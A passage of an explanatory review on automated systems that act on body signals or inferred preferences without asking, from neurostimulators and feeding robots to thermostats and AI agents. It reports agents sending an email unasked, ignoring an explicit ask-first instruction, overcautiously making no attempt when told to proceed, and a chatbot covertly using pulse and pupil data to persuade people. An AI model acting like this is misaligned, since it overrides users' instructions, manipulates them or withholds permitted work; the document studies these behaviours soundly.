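*Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology* (Haag, Starke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 66 clinical studies of closed-loop devices, most of them for epilepsy, Parkinson's disease or tremor. Only one study had a dedicated assessment of ethical issues. None evaluated effects on patients' sense of identity or explicitly discussed self-determination. Fifteen studies measured quality of life after treatment, but only nine had measured it before.

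Medical journals give researchers little room to discuss ethics, so some of these teams may have considered the questions without writing about them. The missing measurements are a bigger problem, because nobody can recover them later. Forty-one studies included reports from patients or families, but mostly about seizures, side effects and how well people tolerated the device. Patients could tell when stimulation was on in some studies and did not notice it in others. One team acknowledged it had no data on this.

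Four papers reported suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or suicides among people with epilepsy implants. Most of those affected had a history of depression, and the sham-controlled trial found no significant difference between people with active and inactive stimulation. This is somewhat reassuring, but a 12-week comparison cannot rule out a rare effect. Haag and colleagues recommend closer monitoring. Patients who cannot feel the stimulation would also find it hard to connect a change in mood with a change in the stimulation.

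### Robots that respond to chewing and facial expressions

People who cannot feed themselves would have to instruct a feeding robot dozens of times in a meal if they had to tell it when to bring each bite. *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) studied two robots that use "implicit control", in which a robot acts by itself but adjusts to the user's natural behaviour. In the WAFFLE system, the user wears glasses with a motion sensor and a microphone that picks up vibrations from chewing and speech. The robot follows a fixed path to the mouth, and the software can only pause it or let it continue. CRAFTT uses a camera to estimate comfort from the user's face, head movements and gaze, then adjusts how fast the robot approaches and how far from the mouth it stops.

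Seventeen people, two of them with motor impairments, compared WAFFLE with a robot that waited for them to open their mouths and one that delivered bites at fixed intervals. Another 26 people, none with impairments, compared CRAFTT with a version that did not adapt. Gupta and colleagues analysed the participants' comments, and all 11 about effort said that the adaptive systems reduced it. Each system also received 15 comments relevant to responsiveness, of which 11 for WAFFLE and 13 for CRAFTT described feeling in control when the robot reacted to the user. One participant with an impairment said of WAFFLE, "it stopped when I wanted to".

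People felt more in control when the robot's behaviour was easy to predict from their own. WAFFLE waited while they chewed or talked, as a considerate human helper would, so they could hold a conversation over dinner. CRAFTT suited people with opposite preferences, becoming faster for one participant and slower for another. Mistakes made people feel less in control. When WAFFLE missed that someone was still chewing, they had to watch the robot, and some people felt they had to sit unnaturally still. A few preferred to open their mouth for each bite because it was a clear signal. One of them complained that delaying WAFFLE meant "coming up with something" to do.

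This evidence about control is limited, because one person coded the comments for each robot and CRAFTT's participants were asked only which version they would keep using and why, not whether they felt in control. Gupta and colleagues also define a sense of control as the perception that one's behaviour influences the robot, not the ability to stop it. They suggest that designers could add an explicit safety override. WAFFLE probably needs an override less than CRAFTT does, because people can chew or talk on purpose to keep the spoon away, but few can reliably control the small facial movements that CRAFTT reads.

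### Automation that adapts to an operator

A cockpit could reduce distractions when a pilot is overloaded or tired. Doing so is harder to justify than adjusting insulin, because the link between the pilot's state and the danger is much less certain. Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, distinguishes three claims that each need their own evidence: that the operator is in a certain state, that something is likely to go wrong, and that a particular intervention would help.

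A person's physiological state can change without creating a hazard. Vogl cites a flight simulator study in which physiological signs of fatigue appeared while performance stayed fairly stable. Some people compensate by trying harder, and a pilot's pulse should rise during a demanding landing. Vogl therefore allows a system to predict a specific event, such as drifting off course within the next 30 seconds, without first labeling the person's psychological state, if researchers have tested that prediction against what later happened.

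Even an accurate forecast only describes what is likely if the system does nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pilot has a 6 percent chance of drifting off course. Hiding unimportant alerts might reduce this to 4 percent, with little downside. Switching on the autopilot might reduce it to 1 percent, but add an 8 percent chance that the pilot misunderstands whether they or the autopilot is flying. The forecast alone can't determine which action to take, because the expected-utility rule from the previous section also depends on how much each action helps, and only a test of the action can measure that. Acting more often doesn't necessarily help more either. In one comparison Vogl cites, triggers based on heart rate shifted tasks between person and machine more often than triggers based on performance, and the benefits depended on the task.

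Vogl illustrates this with a hypothetical pilot flying a landing approach by hand. Head movements spoil the EEG, so the system discards it and uses a set of sensors that engineers have validated without EEG. The pilot's body shows more activation than usual, but this is normal for an approach, and flying performance is good. The system can't tell healthy engagement from strained effort, but it forecasts a low risk, so it does nothing. It makes a reversible change only later, when the pilot's gaze narrows, radio replies slow down and the aircraft starts to stray. The pilot keeps control of the aircraft.

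If a sensor fails, the system may give no warning even when the pilot is in danger, so Vogl wants designers to decide in advance what the system does when it can no longer forecast reliably. The whole design is still a proposal, and Vogl says nobody has yet shown that it leads to better decisions than simpler designs.

### What the successful systems share

The medical devices act on a quantity that researchers can measure and have linked to the patient's health. This can work even when the patient's concern is subjective. Lu and Miao describe spinal cord stimulators for chronic pain that measure how strongly the spinal cord responds to each pulse, rather than the pain itself, and keep that response steady as the patient moves. In the trial they cite, pain had fallen by at least half in 79 percent of patients after a year. The measurement does not have to be perfect. Koeglsperger and colleagues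 note that beta rhythms explain only 17 to 20 percent of the differences in symptom severity between patients, although they may follow changes within one patient more closely.

These medical devices measure bodily quantities, such as glucose or tremor, and act on a goal chosen beforehand. They therefore avoid the weakest step between signal and action, which is inferring what the wearer wants. The pump can act on high glucose because the wearer, or the parents of a small child, agreed to the goal of controlling it when treatment began.

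But agreeing on a goal does not settle every trade-off. Haag and colleagues describe a patient with tremor who left the stimulator off because using it would mean more operations to replace the battery. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that about 45 percent of patients in ADAPT-PD preferred adaptive stimulation even though it gave them fewer hours of good on-time. They may have valued steadier symptoms or fewer side effects at certain times of day, or they may have expected the newer treatment to be better. Either way, a device set to maximise on-time would have given these patients the treatment they liked less. They could get the one they preferred only because the trial asked them and let them switch.

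The successful systems can also do only a few things. A deep brain stimulator can only vary its stimulation between two limits that a clinician has tested on that patient, and WAFFLE can only pause or advance a spoon. *Decision-centered wearable biosensors for personalized rehabilitation* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends similar limits for rehabilitation devices, and recommends that a system adapt less, call in a clinician or enter a safe state when its readings become unreliable. Such limits make it possible to test the full range of what a system might do, but they don't make its actions harmless, since an insulin overdose can kill.

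Finally, asking would prevent these systems from working as intended, because nobody could approve a pulse within half a second or wake every few minutes to approve a dose. This applies less to the feeding robots, because users can signal for each bite and a few prefer to.

### Which of these conditions a mood-sensing assistant meets

The smartwatch assistant from the earlier sections has no comparable target. Among the Dutch students who wore a Garmin watch, its stress score was almost unrelated to how stressed they said they felt. Electrodes in the brain would give a clearer signal, but Lu and Miao still class closed-loop stimulation for depression as exploratory, based on a single patient who recovered quickly and stayed well.

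Patients may also object more to a system that acts on mood than to one that acts on tremor. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 57 percent of the researchers interviewed raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control. One imagined a patient saying that "a tremor doesn't represent me", whereas mood and anxiety are much closer to a person's sense of self.

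The wearer could still choose a goal in advance, such as dimmer lights on stressful evenings, and limit how far the lights may dim. Dimming the lights would then meet two of the conditions, even though the assistant measures stress poorly. Cancelling a meeting meets almost none of them. The wearer has not chosen a goal that determines which meetings to give up, cancelling affects other people, and there is usually plenty of time to ask.

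Adjusting the bedroom temperature overnight is a better candidate, because the wearer is asleep during the changes but can choose an acceptable range before going to bed. A thermostat can already keep the room within that range, though, so adding pulse readings would be justified only if the wearer slept better than with the thermostat alone.

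## When people regret that a system acted for them

If a smartwatch assistant cancels its wearer's meeting without asking, the wearer can be unhappy for several reasons. The cancellation may have been a mistake, because the wearer wanted to go. The wearer may find the evening free and not know why. Or the wearer may have wanted the meeting cancelled and understand what happened, but still wish the assistant had asked, perhaps because they would have preferred to tell a colleague in person.

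Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, call this last reaction delegation regret, meaning regret that a system acted without authorization even though it did the task well. They distinguish it from a trust violation, in which the system gets something wrong, and from automation surprise, a term from cockpit research for confusion about what a system did, even when it acted correctly. Better predictions reduce errors and explanations reduce confusion, but neither helps a wearer who wanted to make the decision.

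When a system cancels a meeting, the user may dislike the result, misunderstand what happened, and regret that the system acted for them, all at once. To demonstrate delegation regret, a study therefore has to show that people objected even though the result was good and they understood what had happened.

### Twenty students and an email

Pochampally and colleagues gave 20 computer science undergraduates five tasks to complete with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent like this one. After each task, the students rated on five-point scales how successful the agent had been, how much they trusted it and how strongly they wanted it to ask before acting.

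| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The researchers considered the last task the one with the highest stakes, since a student who submitted the wrong file could lose marks. Yet it was the task students least wanted to be asked about. The agent only identified the file, and the student could check it before submitting anything, but the email went out without a preview and could not be recalled. The researchers conclude that high stakes alone do not make people want to be asked. They suggest that people want to be asked when an action is irreversible and visible to others.

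All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One thought sending it without asking was risky but added that the agent "did a good job with the information provided", which is close to a pure case of delegation regret. The reaction to the scheduling task was milder, with eight students surprised that the agent had saved the schedule as a file as well as displaying it. Nobody else could see the file and it was easy to delete, so a notice would probably have been enough.

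The evidence for regret is weaker than these numbers suggest. The researchers inferred regret from comments, many of which answered a question about the most confusing or risky part of each task. An email sent without a preview is an obvious answer to that question, and a student can call something risky without regretting it. The email also got the lowest rating for success, so some students may have disliked what it said. It was rated lowest for how well they understood in advance what the agent would do, although the differences on that scale were not statistically significant. Errors and confusion could both have contributed to the comments.

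The instructions had also told students to get the email sent. One student acknowledged asking the agent to send it but still wanted a final check because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". The students were therefore objecting to the lack of a final check on something they had requested. People would probably object more to a smartwatch assistant that cancels a meeting without being asked, but this study did not test that.

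Every student did the tasks in the same order, with the email second, so some of the reaction may have been surprise at seeing the agent do something irreversible for the first time. The students also knew that the email went to a test account, and Pochampally and colleagues expect stronger reactions to real emails. That is plausible, but an agent that handled real emails would also save people time, which could make them more forgiving. In this study, 18 of the 20 students considered the agent riskier than an ordinary chatbot, but none ruled out using it.

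### Trust after an ignored instruction

Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, controlled the quality of the result more tightly. They had 30 students and professionals read logs of an AI agent helping a user over a simulated week, with the agent's work correct throughout. At three points in the week, participants imagined being the user and rated their trust in the agent from 1 to 5.

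In one log, a user taking a language class tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. On day 2, the agent asks first. On day 3, the user repeats the instruction. On day 4, the agent adds a session without asking and then tells the user. The session is useful and doesn't conflict with anything, and the user can delete it at any time.

Trust fell by 1.86 points on average when an agent stopped respecting the user's wishes about being asked, and rose by only 1.27 points when an agent started respecting them again. In logs where the agent complied, then didn't, then complied again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants considered the final action appropriate. A second breach in a row lowered trust by only another 0.44 points.

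Errors cannot explain this fall, and confusion probably can't either, because the agent reported what it had done. But the agent had disobeyed an explicit instruction, whereas an assistant that acts on an unstated preference may not be disobeying anyone. Participants seem to have judged the agents mainly on obedience. When two agents did equally good work, participants who would have given the user's instruction themselves chose the agent that followed it 85.7 percent of the time, and those who would not have given it chose that agent 90.6 percent of the time.

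The 1.86-point average also includes the opposite fault, in which the agent asked even though the user had told it to go ahead. One participant stopped trusting an agent because it "asked the user again twice" after being told not to.

People may mind unnecessary questions less than unapproved actions, though. Oh and colleagues also had participants choose between an agent that followed the user's wishes about asking but made a small mistake, and one that ignored those wishes but did flawless work. Participants chose the agent that followed the user's wishes 68.3 percent of the time when the user wanted to be asked, but only 15.0 percent of the time when the user wanted the agent to go ahead. Part of this difference may come from the test's design, because an agent that asks gives the user a chance to correct its mistake, while an agent that goes ahead has already made it.

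Developers who use AI models to grade their assistants could easily miss this loss of trust. Oh and colleagues ran 23 combinations of AI models and agent software with simulated users, then had other AI models judge how much a user would trust each agent. The judges' ratings correlated at 0.70 with how well the agent did its tasks, but only at 0.23 with whether it acted or asked as the user wished. The agents were often too cautious. When simulated users wanted them to go ahead, the agents made no valid attempt in 77 percent of cases.

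### When unrequested work is welcome

The same 30 participants were often happy for an agent to do work nobody had requested, as long as it did not get in the way. They accepted correct but unrequested help 26.7 percent of the time when it competed with what the user was doing. They accepted unrequested help 97.8 percent of the time when the agent worked while the user was asleep or otherwise inactive, even if the result needed corrections in the morning.

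The scenarios explain much of this jump. In one, the user is finishing a job application that needs 8 points of a limited AI allowance. The agent offers to write up the user's work history for the next application, but this would leave only 4 points for the current one, so declining is common sense. When immediate help required only ten minutes of reviewing, 64.4 percent still preferred to get it overnight, a much smaller majority. The 97.8 percent figure also comes from asking whether people would use a flawed draft rather than start from scratch, so it partly measures how useful an existing draft is.

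Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply dislike unrequested action. Unlike the students' email, the overnight work was private and users could throw it away. One participant nevertheless preferred the agent to work during the day, because at night "I cannot correct it midway if it takes the wrong direction".

People may also grow more comfortable with an assistant that adapts to them. In a 34-person study in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), participants reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort over several sessions as the assistant learned their preferences. But they were responding to scenarios rather than using the assistant in their daily lives.

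### Living with a learning thermostat

Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 American households that had installed the first Nest thermostat and lived with it for weeks or months. The Nest inferred preferences from behaviour and acted on them without asking. It built a schedule from the changes people made by hand, and switched to an energy-saving temperature when its motion sensor had detected nobody for about two hours.

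Many complaints were about wrong guesses. One man turned the temperature down for his visiting pregnant daughter, and his Nest thermostat began repeating the change every day. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he said, and he was considering uninstalling it. Another participant called the thermostat "arrogant" for changing a temperature they had just set.

Users also complained that they could not tell what the Nest was learning from, whether it had finished learning, or how several people's adjustments would affect it. One man deleted some temporary changes from his schedule, found that the thermostat had stopped learning, and assumed it was his own fault.

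These households installed the Nest knowing that it would act without asking, and they mostly objected that it guessed badly or was hard to correct, so their complaints don't clearly show regret about delegating. Nine participants said it remembered their settings well enough, and many of them had regular routines. Eight said the learning did not work well, but they generally left it on as long as it made no drastic changes to the schedules they had set.

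A man working at home turned off the Nest thermostat feature that responds to an empty house after the Nest failed to detect him and the house reached about 80°F. He then walked past the sensor every hour for six hours to make sure. A week later, he regretted his decision when he found that the air conditioning had been running all day while he was out. He still left the feature off because he expected it to fail again. A fair count of regrets would include cases like his, in which people wish that a system had acted.

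### Suggestions compared with automation

*How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?* (Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues, 2016) compared letting a thermostat act automatically with suggesting schedules to its users. The researchers installed Nest thermostats in 36 homes, which they divided into three groups. One group used the Nest's automatic features, and another programmed the thermostat by hand. The third also programmed it by hand, but received an email with three suggested schedules, based on when the home was usually empty, and could activate one with a click.

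The homes that received suggestions saved 12.4 percent more energy than the automated homes and 4.7 percent more than homes with neither. Eight of the 13 homes accepted a suggestion. One woman liked that her family was "taking charge of our own actions". One man said he loved it "because somebody was thinking for me", though he was glad to be spared only the analysis and still made the decision himself. Another woman turned down a schedule that would have warmed the house at night because she was already having hot flashes, which the system had no way to detect.

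This comparison does not isolate the effect of asking. The suggestions came from a model of when people were home, while the Nest's automatic schedule came from their manual adjustments, so the suggested schedules may have been better for that reason. The researchers also measured energy, not regret. But the result shows that a system can leave the decision to the user without becoming less effective.

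Agreeing to a schedule also did not prevent later confusion. One woman accepted a suggested schedule and thought it was working well. At the final interview, she discovered that it included a setting of 83°F. She remembered seeing that temperature on the thermostat and repeatedly turning it down, without realizing that it came from the schedule.

### What an override reveals

The overrides a thermostat records are an unreliable count of regrets, because people also override plans they made themselves. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) studied smart thermostats that followed a programmed schedule, using two randomized experiments with 1,385 California households. Households overrode the schedule nearly 1.7 times a day on average, and the thermostats had no significant effect on energy use. Most of these people probably wanted a different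 setting at that moment and were not upset that a machine had acted for them.

*Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019) found that people living alone changed the thermostat by hand 0.9 times a day, so disagreements within families can't explain all manual changes. A thermostat that inferred people's preferences might therefore be doing no worse than an ordinary schedule if they overrode it once a day.

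Cases in which an outside party changes the temperature are more informative. Some electricity companies adjust their customers' air conditioning when demand is high. *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (2021) analysed 6,389 thermostats in North America and found an override rate of 12.9 percent. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* found a rate of 35 percent in data from ecobee users. These rates differ too much for either to be a reliable guide to how people react in general.

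In at least one experiment, people seem to have been content not to be asked. According to Resources' *Savings versus Comfort*, researchers randomly encouraged ecobee customers in Ontario to sign up for software that adjusts the thermostat as electricity prices change. The software cut air conditioning during the most expensive hours, which left some homes warmer than their occupants preferred. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) reports that customers seldom overrode it, even when they were uncomfortable. The researchers conclude that these customers were willing to accept slight discomfort to save money.

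Some people may not override a thermostat because they are out or haven't noticed the change. Absence is an unlikely explanation here, since the temperature rose mainly for customers who were usually home during the day. But these customers had signed up for the feature, its purpose was clear, and they got the savings. An assistant that cancels a meeting because of a raised pulse would usually meet none of these conditions.

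### Regret after pressing send

A study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude suggests that people can regret even actions they approved, so an approval step would not be a complete solution. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations without reading users' messages directly. They identified about 50 cases in which people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

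These users had the preview that the students in the OpenClaw study wanted, and they pressed send themselves. Many were unhappy about how the other person reacted, but some also felt that the words were not their own. A preview lets people object, but they can still approve something that doesn't reflect what they want to say. This differs from approving a request without reading it, because these users may have read every word.

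The study cannot show how common this regret is, because the researchers could detect it only if users returned to the same conversation and mentioned it. People who were pleased with their messages had little reason to do so. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm. A company that relied on such ratings could conclude that its users were satisfied when some would later feel regret.

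### Reversibility and visibility to others

The best available guess is that people are most likely to regret an unapproved action if they cannot undo it and other people can see it. The OpenClaw study supports this only indirectly. The email had both features and the saved schedule had neither, so comparing them cannot show which feature matters more. Pochampally and colleagues propose varying the two independently while keeping the stakes the same. For example, an assistant could permanently delete a private voice memo, which is irreversible but invisible to others, or change a wearer's status from "available" to "busy", which colleagues can see but the wearer can change back.

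Irreversibility should matter because the person cannot correct a wrong guess, and visibility should matter because other people will usually assume that the person chose the action. A professor would read the agent's email as the student's own words, and a follow-up message would not change that first impression. This helps explain how someone can regret a well-written email. These reasons suggest that r, the penalty for acting unasked in the earlier decision rule, is higher for sending a message than for drafting one, although a five-point rating can't be converted into a value for r.

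But an action that is private and easy to undo can still damage trust. The review session in the language-class scenario was both, yet adding it without approval counted against the agent because the user had said to ask first. Being able to undo an action also helps only if people know what to undo. The woman who kept turning down the 83°F setting could have changed her schedule at any time, but she did not know it was the cause.

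A change to the lights or temperature is private for someone who lives alone, but in a family home it affects other people. One man in Yang and Newman's study set his Nest by hand because he did not want it to learn from his relatives' adjustments. In the study of suggested schedules, one household had to revise its new schedule because the house was getting too warm for the fish tank.

When a system buys something automatically, the buyer can often return an unwanted item, but this takes some effort, and others who share the account may see the charge. Xuan and colleagues use "Always ask before purchases over $50" as an example of a preference that an assistant should learn, which implies that it could make cheaper purchases without asking. One of the logs that Oh and colleagues used involved grocery shopping, but participants were not spending their own money. This is too little evidence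 to predict how people would react to a real charge for something they wanted but had not ordered.

### Actions triggered by body signals

The evidence on regret comes from other kinds of automation, mainly software agents and thermostats, none of which acted on pulse, skin conductance or brain activity. The feeding robots and brain stimulators in the previous section did act on body signals, but the researchers mostly asked people which version they preferred or how much control they felt, rather than whether they regretted particular actions.

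Regret could be more common when a system acts on body signals. A thermostat's owner can look up the schedule, but a wearer will not remember their skin conductance, so they cannot easily tell why an assistant cancelled their plans. The stress that prompted the cancellation may also have passed by the time they see it, so they judge the decision while calm. On the other hand, someone who was too overwhelmed to answer a question might be especially glad that the assistant did not ask one.

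A field experiment could test for delegation regret using low-stakes actions such as dimming the lights. Each time a wearer's watch detected stress, the assistant would randomly either ask first or act without asking. The next day, and again a week later, researchers would ask wearers whether the change had been right, whether they had understood why it happened, and whether they would have wanted to be asked. If wearers answered yes to all three questions about changes made without asking, that would be direct evidence of delegation regret.

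## How acting on signals changes the person and the next inference

When a smartwatch assistant dims the lights, the wearer may turn them back up, do nothing, or react in a way that a sensor can detect. A closed-loop system uses the result to judge its guess and adjust the next one. This works well for an insulin pump, because the next glucose reading does not depend on what the wearer thinks of the dose. Evidence about a preference is much weaker, because people correct a system late or not at all, and the system's action, or just a message about what their body is doing, can change what they feel and how they answer.

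### Learning from corrections

People often train robots by taking over when something goes wrong, so robotics researchers have looked closely at these corrections. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot through three tasks, about 200,000 steps in all. Separately trained software scored each action and how close the robot was to succeeding. The robot's current action was about equally good whether or not the person took over, but takeovers came after its progress had stalled or reversed.

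A correction may therefore be a response to the last few minutes rather than to the last action. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) makes a similar assumption, modelling an expert who steps in once the total error within a time window exceeds a threshold. If the wearer turns the lights up, the assistant's most recent adjustment may not be the one they disliked.

The corrections were also worse than deliberate demonstrations of the same tasks, and they often differed from the solution the robot eventually learned, which worked just as well. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore reward the robot for corrected actions to encourage it to try them, but don't treat those actions as the right answer.

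This reward could teach a robot to make the mistakes that cause people to step in, because reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, normally passes credit back to whatever led to the reward. The researchers prevent this by keeping a second estimate of value that ignores this reward and passing credit back using only that estimate. A home assistant that counted every touch of the dimmer as useful engagement would need a similar safeguard.

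### When nobody objects

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, argue that robots should also learn from the moments when a supervisor does not intervene, because choosing not to intervene means the robot's actions were good enough. Their own model shows when this fails. Slightly simplified, it is

probability of correcting = Φ(gain − c)

The gain is how much better the person's own action would be than what they expect from the robot, and c is the effort of correcting the robot. Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function, turns the result into a probability. For example, Φ(−1) is 0.16, Φ(0) is 0.50 and Φ(1) is 0.84.

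Suppose the assistant considers it equally likely that the wearer dislikes the dimmed lights (a gain of 1 from correcting them) or likes them (a gain of −1). If correcting them takes no effort (c = 0), a wearer who dislikes them stays silent 16 percent of the time, and silence raises the probability that the wearer likes them from 0.50 to 0.84. If c is 2, perhaps because the switch is across the room, a wearer who dislikes them stays silent 84 percent of the time, and silence raises the probability only to 0.54.

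Thirty silent evenings are not independent evidence if the wearer has given up. Treating them as independent would then overstate the probability, raising it to 0.99 even when c is 2. Some of the Nest owners in the previous section thought the thermostat's learning worked badly and left it on anyway. A month of silence from them would be little more informative than one evening. *RLIF* (2023) is more cautious. It counts an intervention against the robot but does not count the absence of one for or against it.

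The model also assumes that people notice what the system did, which is often untrue of lighting. Newsham, Donnelly and colleagues, in *The Effect of Ramps in Temperature and Electric Light Level*, reviewed laboratory studies of dimming and concluded that light can drop by up to 20 percent without anyone detecting it, and by more if the change is slow. In one experiment, ten people chose their own light level and did office tasks while the researchers gradually dimmed the lights. The light fell by between 13 and 80 percent before people intervened. Their satisfaction did not seem to suffer, so they may sometimes have stayed silent because they were content, but nobody could tell from silence alone whether a person was content or had not noticed the change.

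Designers can make the lights dim slowly to disrupt the wearer less, but this also removes the feedback they would get from the wearer noticing the change and overriding it. An assistant that learned to minimize overrides might make its changes too gradual for the wearer to notice.

### Brain responses to a mistake

A system could look for signs that the person has noticed a mistake, rather than wait for a correction. EEG can detect a response to perceived errors called an error-related potential. Two papers on training robots with this response, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) and *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), cite as advantages that it is involuntary and doesn't interrupt the task. They criticize earlier systems for treating it as a yes-or-no signal, which ignores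 how uncertain the reading is. Many of those systems also needed calibration for each user.

A Microsoft patent application by Wang, Djuric and colleagues, *Physiological feedback for predictive models*, describes a system that uses gaze to check that the user is paying attention to a prediction, then EEG or pupil width to judge whether the user perceives an error. The system can then replace the prediction or retrain the model.

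A person can perceive an error without objecting to the result. Someone might be startled when the lights dim and then be glad of the change. Pupil width would be an especially poor guide here, because dim light itself widens the pupils.

### A chatbot with access to pulse and pupils

A system can also influence people by how it uses their signals, even if they don't know it has them. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people each hold four spoken conversations with a chatbot while wearing a virtual reality headset with a heart-rate sensor and eye cameras. Participants first rated their agreement with 20 statements on topics such as AI ethics and the cost of living, then picked four on which they held a clear position. The chatbot, running on GPT-4 Turbo, argued the opposite side for six to eight minutes in replies of at most two sentences.

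In two of the four conversations, the chatbot received figures after each turn showing how much the person's heart rate and pupil width had varied, along with their resting averages. It also received instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its argument without mentioning the signals. In the other two, it received neither. Participants first had one conversation of each kind without knowing about the sensing. The experimenter then told them about it, and they had one more of each kind.

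| Outcome | Sensing on | Sensing off |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness before disclosure, from 1 to 7 | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| Opinion moved towards the chatbot, before and after disclosure combined | 25 of 47 (53%) | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Opinion moved away from the chatbot, before and after disclosure combined | 6 of 47 | 6 of 46 |
| Average share of replies containing a question, all conversations | 68% | 92% |

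Hidden sensing therefore raised perceived persuasiveness by 1.42 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.66 to 2.17. Adjusting for which kind of conversation came first reduced the difference only slightly, to 1.34. Opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot on average when sensing was on. (The counts leave out three conversations in which the person started out neutral.)

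The experiment cannot show that the body signals themselves made the chatbot more persuasive, because the chatbot received them together with instructions to infer and adapt. In a preliminary test, four judges looked for emotion-based adaptation in the chatbot's replies. They saw it in 251 of 252 judgements when the chatbot had both the data and an instruction to use them, 38 with the instruction alone, 7 with the data alone, and 18 with neither. The combination clearly changed the replies, but the test did not measure persuasion or check whether the data had to be genuine, so a chatbot with the same instructions and someone else's pulse might have been just as persuasive.

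Wei and colleagues also did not test whether the chatbot's inferences were accurate. It may have misread people and still persuaded them, perhaps because it asked fewer questions and made more assertions. The evidence that it influenced people therefore does not depend on whether it understood their emotions.

After disclosure, the advantage in persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer statistically significant. Ratings dropped sharply at that point instead of declining steadily, which suggests that disclosure mattered. But disclosure always came halfway through, so the order of the conversations could also explain the drop. The study found no clear evidence that sensing moved opinions less after disclosure, although with 24 participants it could easily have missed such a difference. One participant who knew about the sensing said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with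 it". Telling people that a system has their data may therefore do little to help them notice its influence.

### False heartbeats

Experiments with fake readings show more directly that inaccurate information about the body can still affect people. In a 1966 experiment described in *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2023), the psychologist Stuart Valins showed 60 male students pictures of seminude women while playing recorded sounds that he said were the students' heartbeats. The students were more attracted to the pictures when the sounds sped up than when they stayed constant. Five later studies with similar designs found the same difference.

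Valins explained the effect as self-persuasion. People who believe their heart has reacted to something convince themselves that they like it. He later tested whether the effect would survive telling participants that the sounds were fake. It did, according to the subtitle of Valins (2005), *Persistent effects of information about internal reactions: Ineffectiveness of debriefing*.

Another explanation is that participants worked out what the experimenter wanted. *False physiological feedback and emotion* (Beck, Elliott and colleagues, 1988) found the effect even when feedback lasted only five seconds, which earlier researchers had considered too short for people to search a picture for reasons to like it. In the paper's last experiment, only participants who said they were supposed to give higher ratings to pictures with feedback did so, whether the feedback concerned heartbeats or eyeblinks.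 This result seriously challenges Valins's claim that people's feelings changed. Under either explanation, though, the ratings mislead a system that learns from them.

Some newer experiments are harder to explain as compliance. In *Exposure to false cardiac feedback alters pain perception and anticipatory cardiac frequency*, Parrotta, Bach and colleagues (2026) played heartbeat sounds to 34 people for a minute before giving them an electric shock. When the sounds were faster than their real pulse, people rated identical shocks as more intense and unpleasant than when the sounds were slower. Their hearts also beat slightly slower, as hearts tend to do when people expect pain. In a second experiment with 29 people, tones that did not sound like heartbeats produced neither difference.

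The change in heart rate was small and only just statistically significant, and the experiment involved electric shocks, unlike a typical evening at home. But if something similar happened with a watch, a false alarm could look like a success. An assistant might wrongly announce that the wearer's heart was racing, dim the lights, and then record a slower pulse that the announcement had caused.

Not every experiment finds an effect. *Cognitive desensitization and avoidance behavior* partly repeated a study that used false heartbeats to suggest to people that they were not afraid of snakes, and found no significant differences in fear. In *Somatosensory false feedback biases emotional ratings through interoceptive embodiment*, Patchitt, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) gave 40 people barely perceptible vibrations that imitated a faster or slower heartbeat as they rated faces. After finding no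 average effect on the ratings, the researchers analyzed how ratings changed within each 20-second block, and only then found a bias.

Most of the 25 studies that Sun and colleagues reviewed found some effect on emotion, but the reviewers rated only four of them as good quality. Feedback about the body can probably change what people report feeling, but it is much less clear how large or lasting the change would be in daily life.

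### Deferring to a sensor

A smartwatch assistant would normally display a label such as "stressed". Hollis and colleagues (2018), in *On Being Told How We Feel*, tested such labels on 64 people, using skin conductance data. The system told one group that the data showed they were "alert and engaged", told another that it showed they were "stressed", and gave a third no interpretation. The label significantly influenced how people judged their own emotions. Participants described ways of testing the system but still deferred to it, and some overrode their own judgement because they believed it had information about their feelings that they lacked.

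In a separate survey of 188 people, many expected automatic emotion tracking to provide objective measurements. The Garmin stress score discussed earlier is not reliable enough to justify that expectation. If people defer to a label they have already seen, their agreement is weak evidence that the label was correct.

Believing that their body has reacted can also affect people's opinions. In *The Effects of False Physiological Feedback and Subject Relevance upon Belief Acceptance*, Beck and Davis (1982) gave smokers and nonsmokers false heart-rate readings during an antismoking message. Readings that suggested a stronger reaction made people more likely to accept the message.

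### How a wrong inference comes to look right

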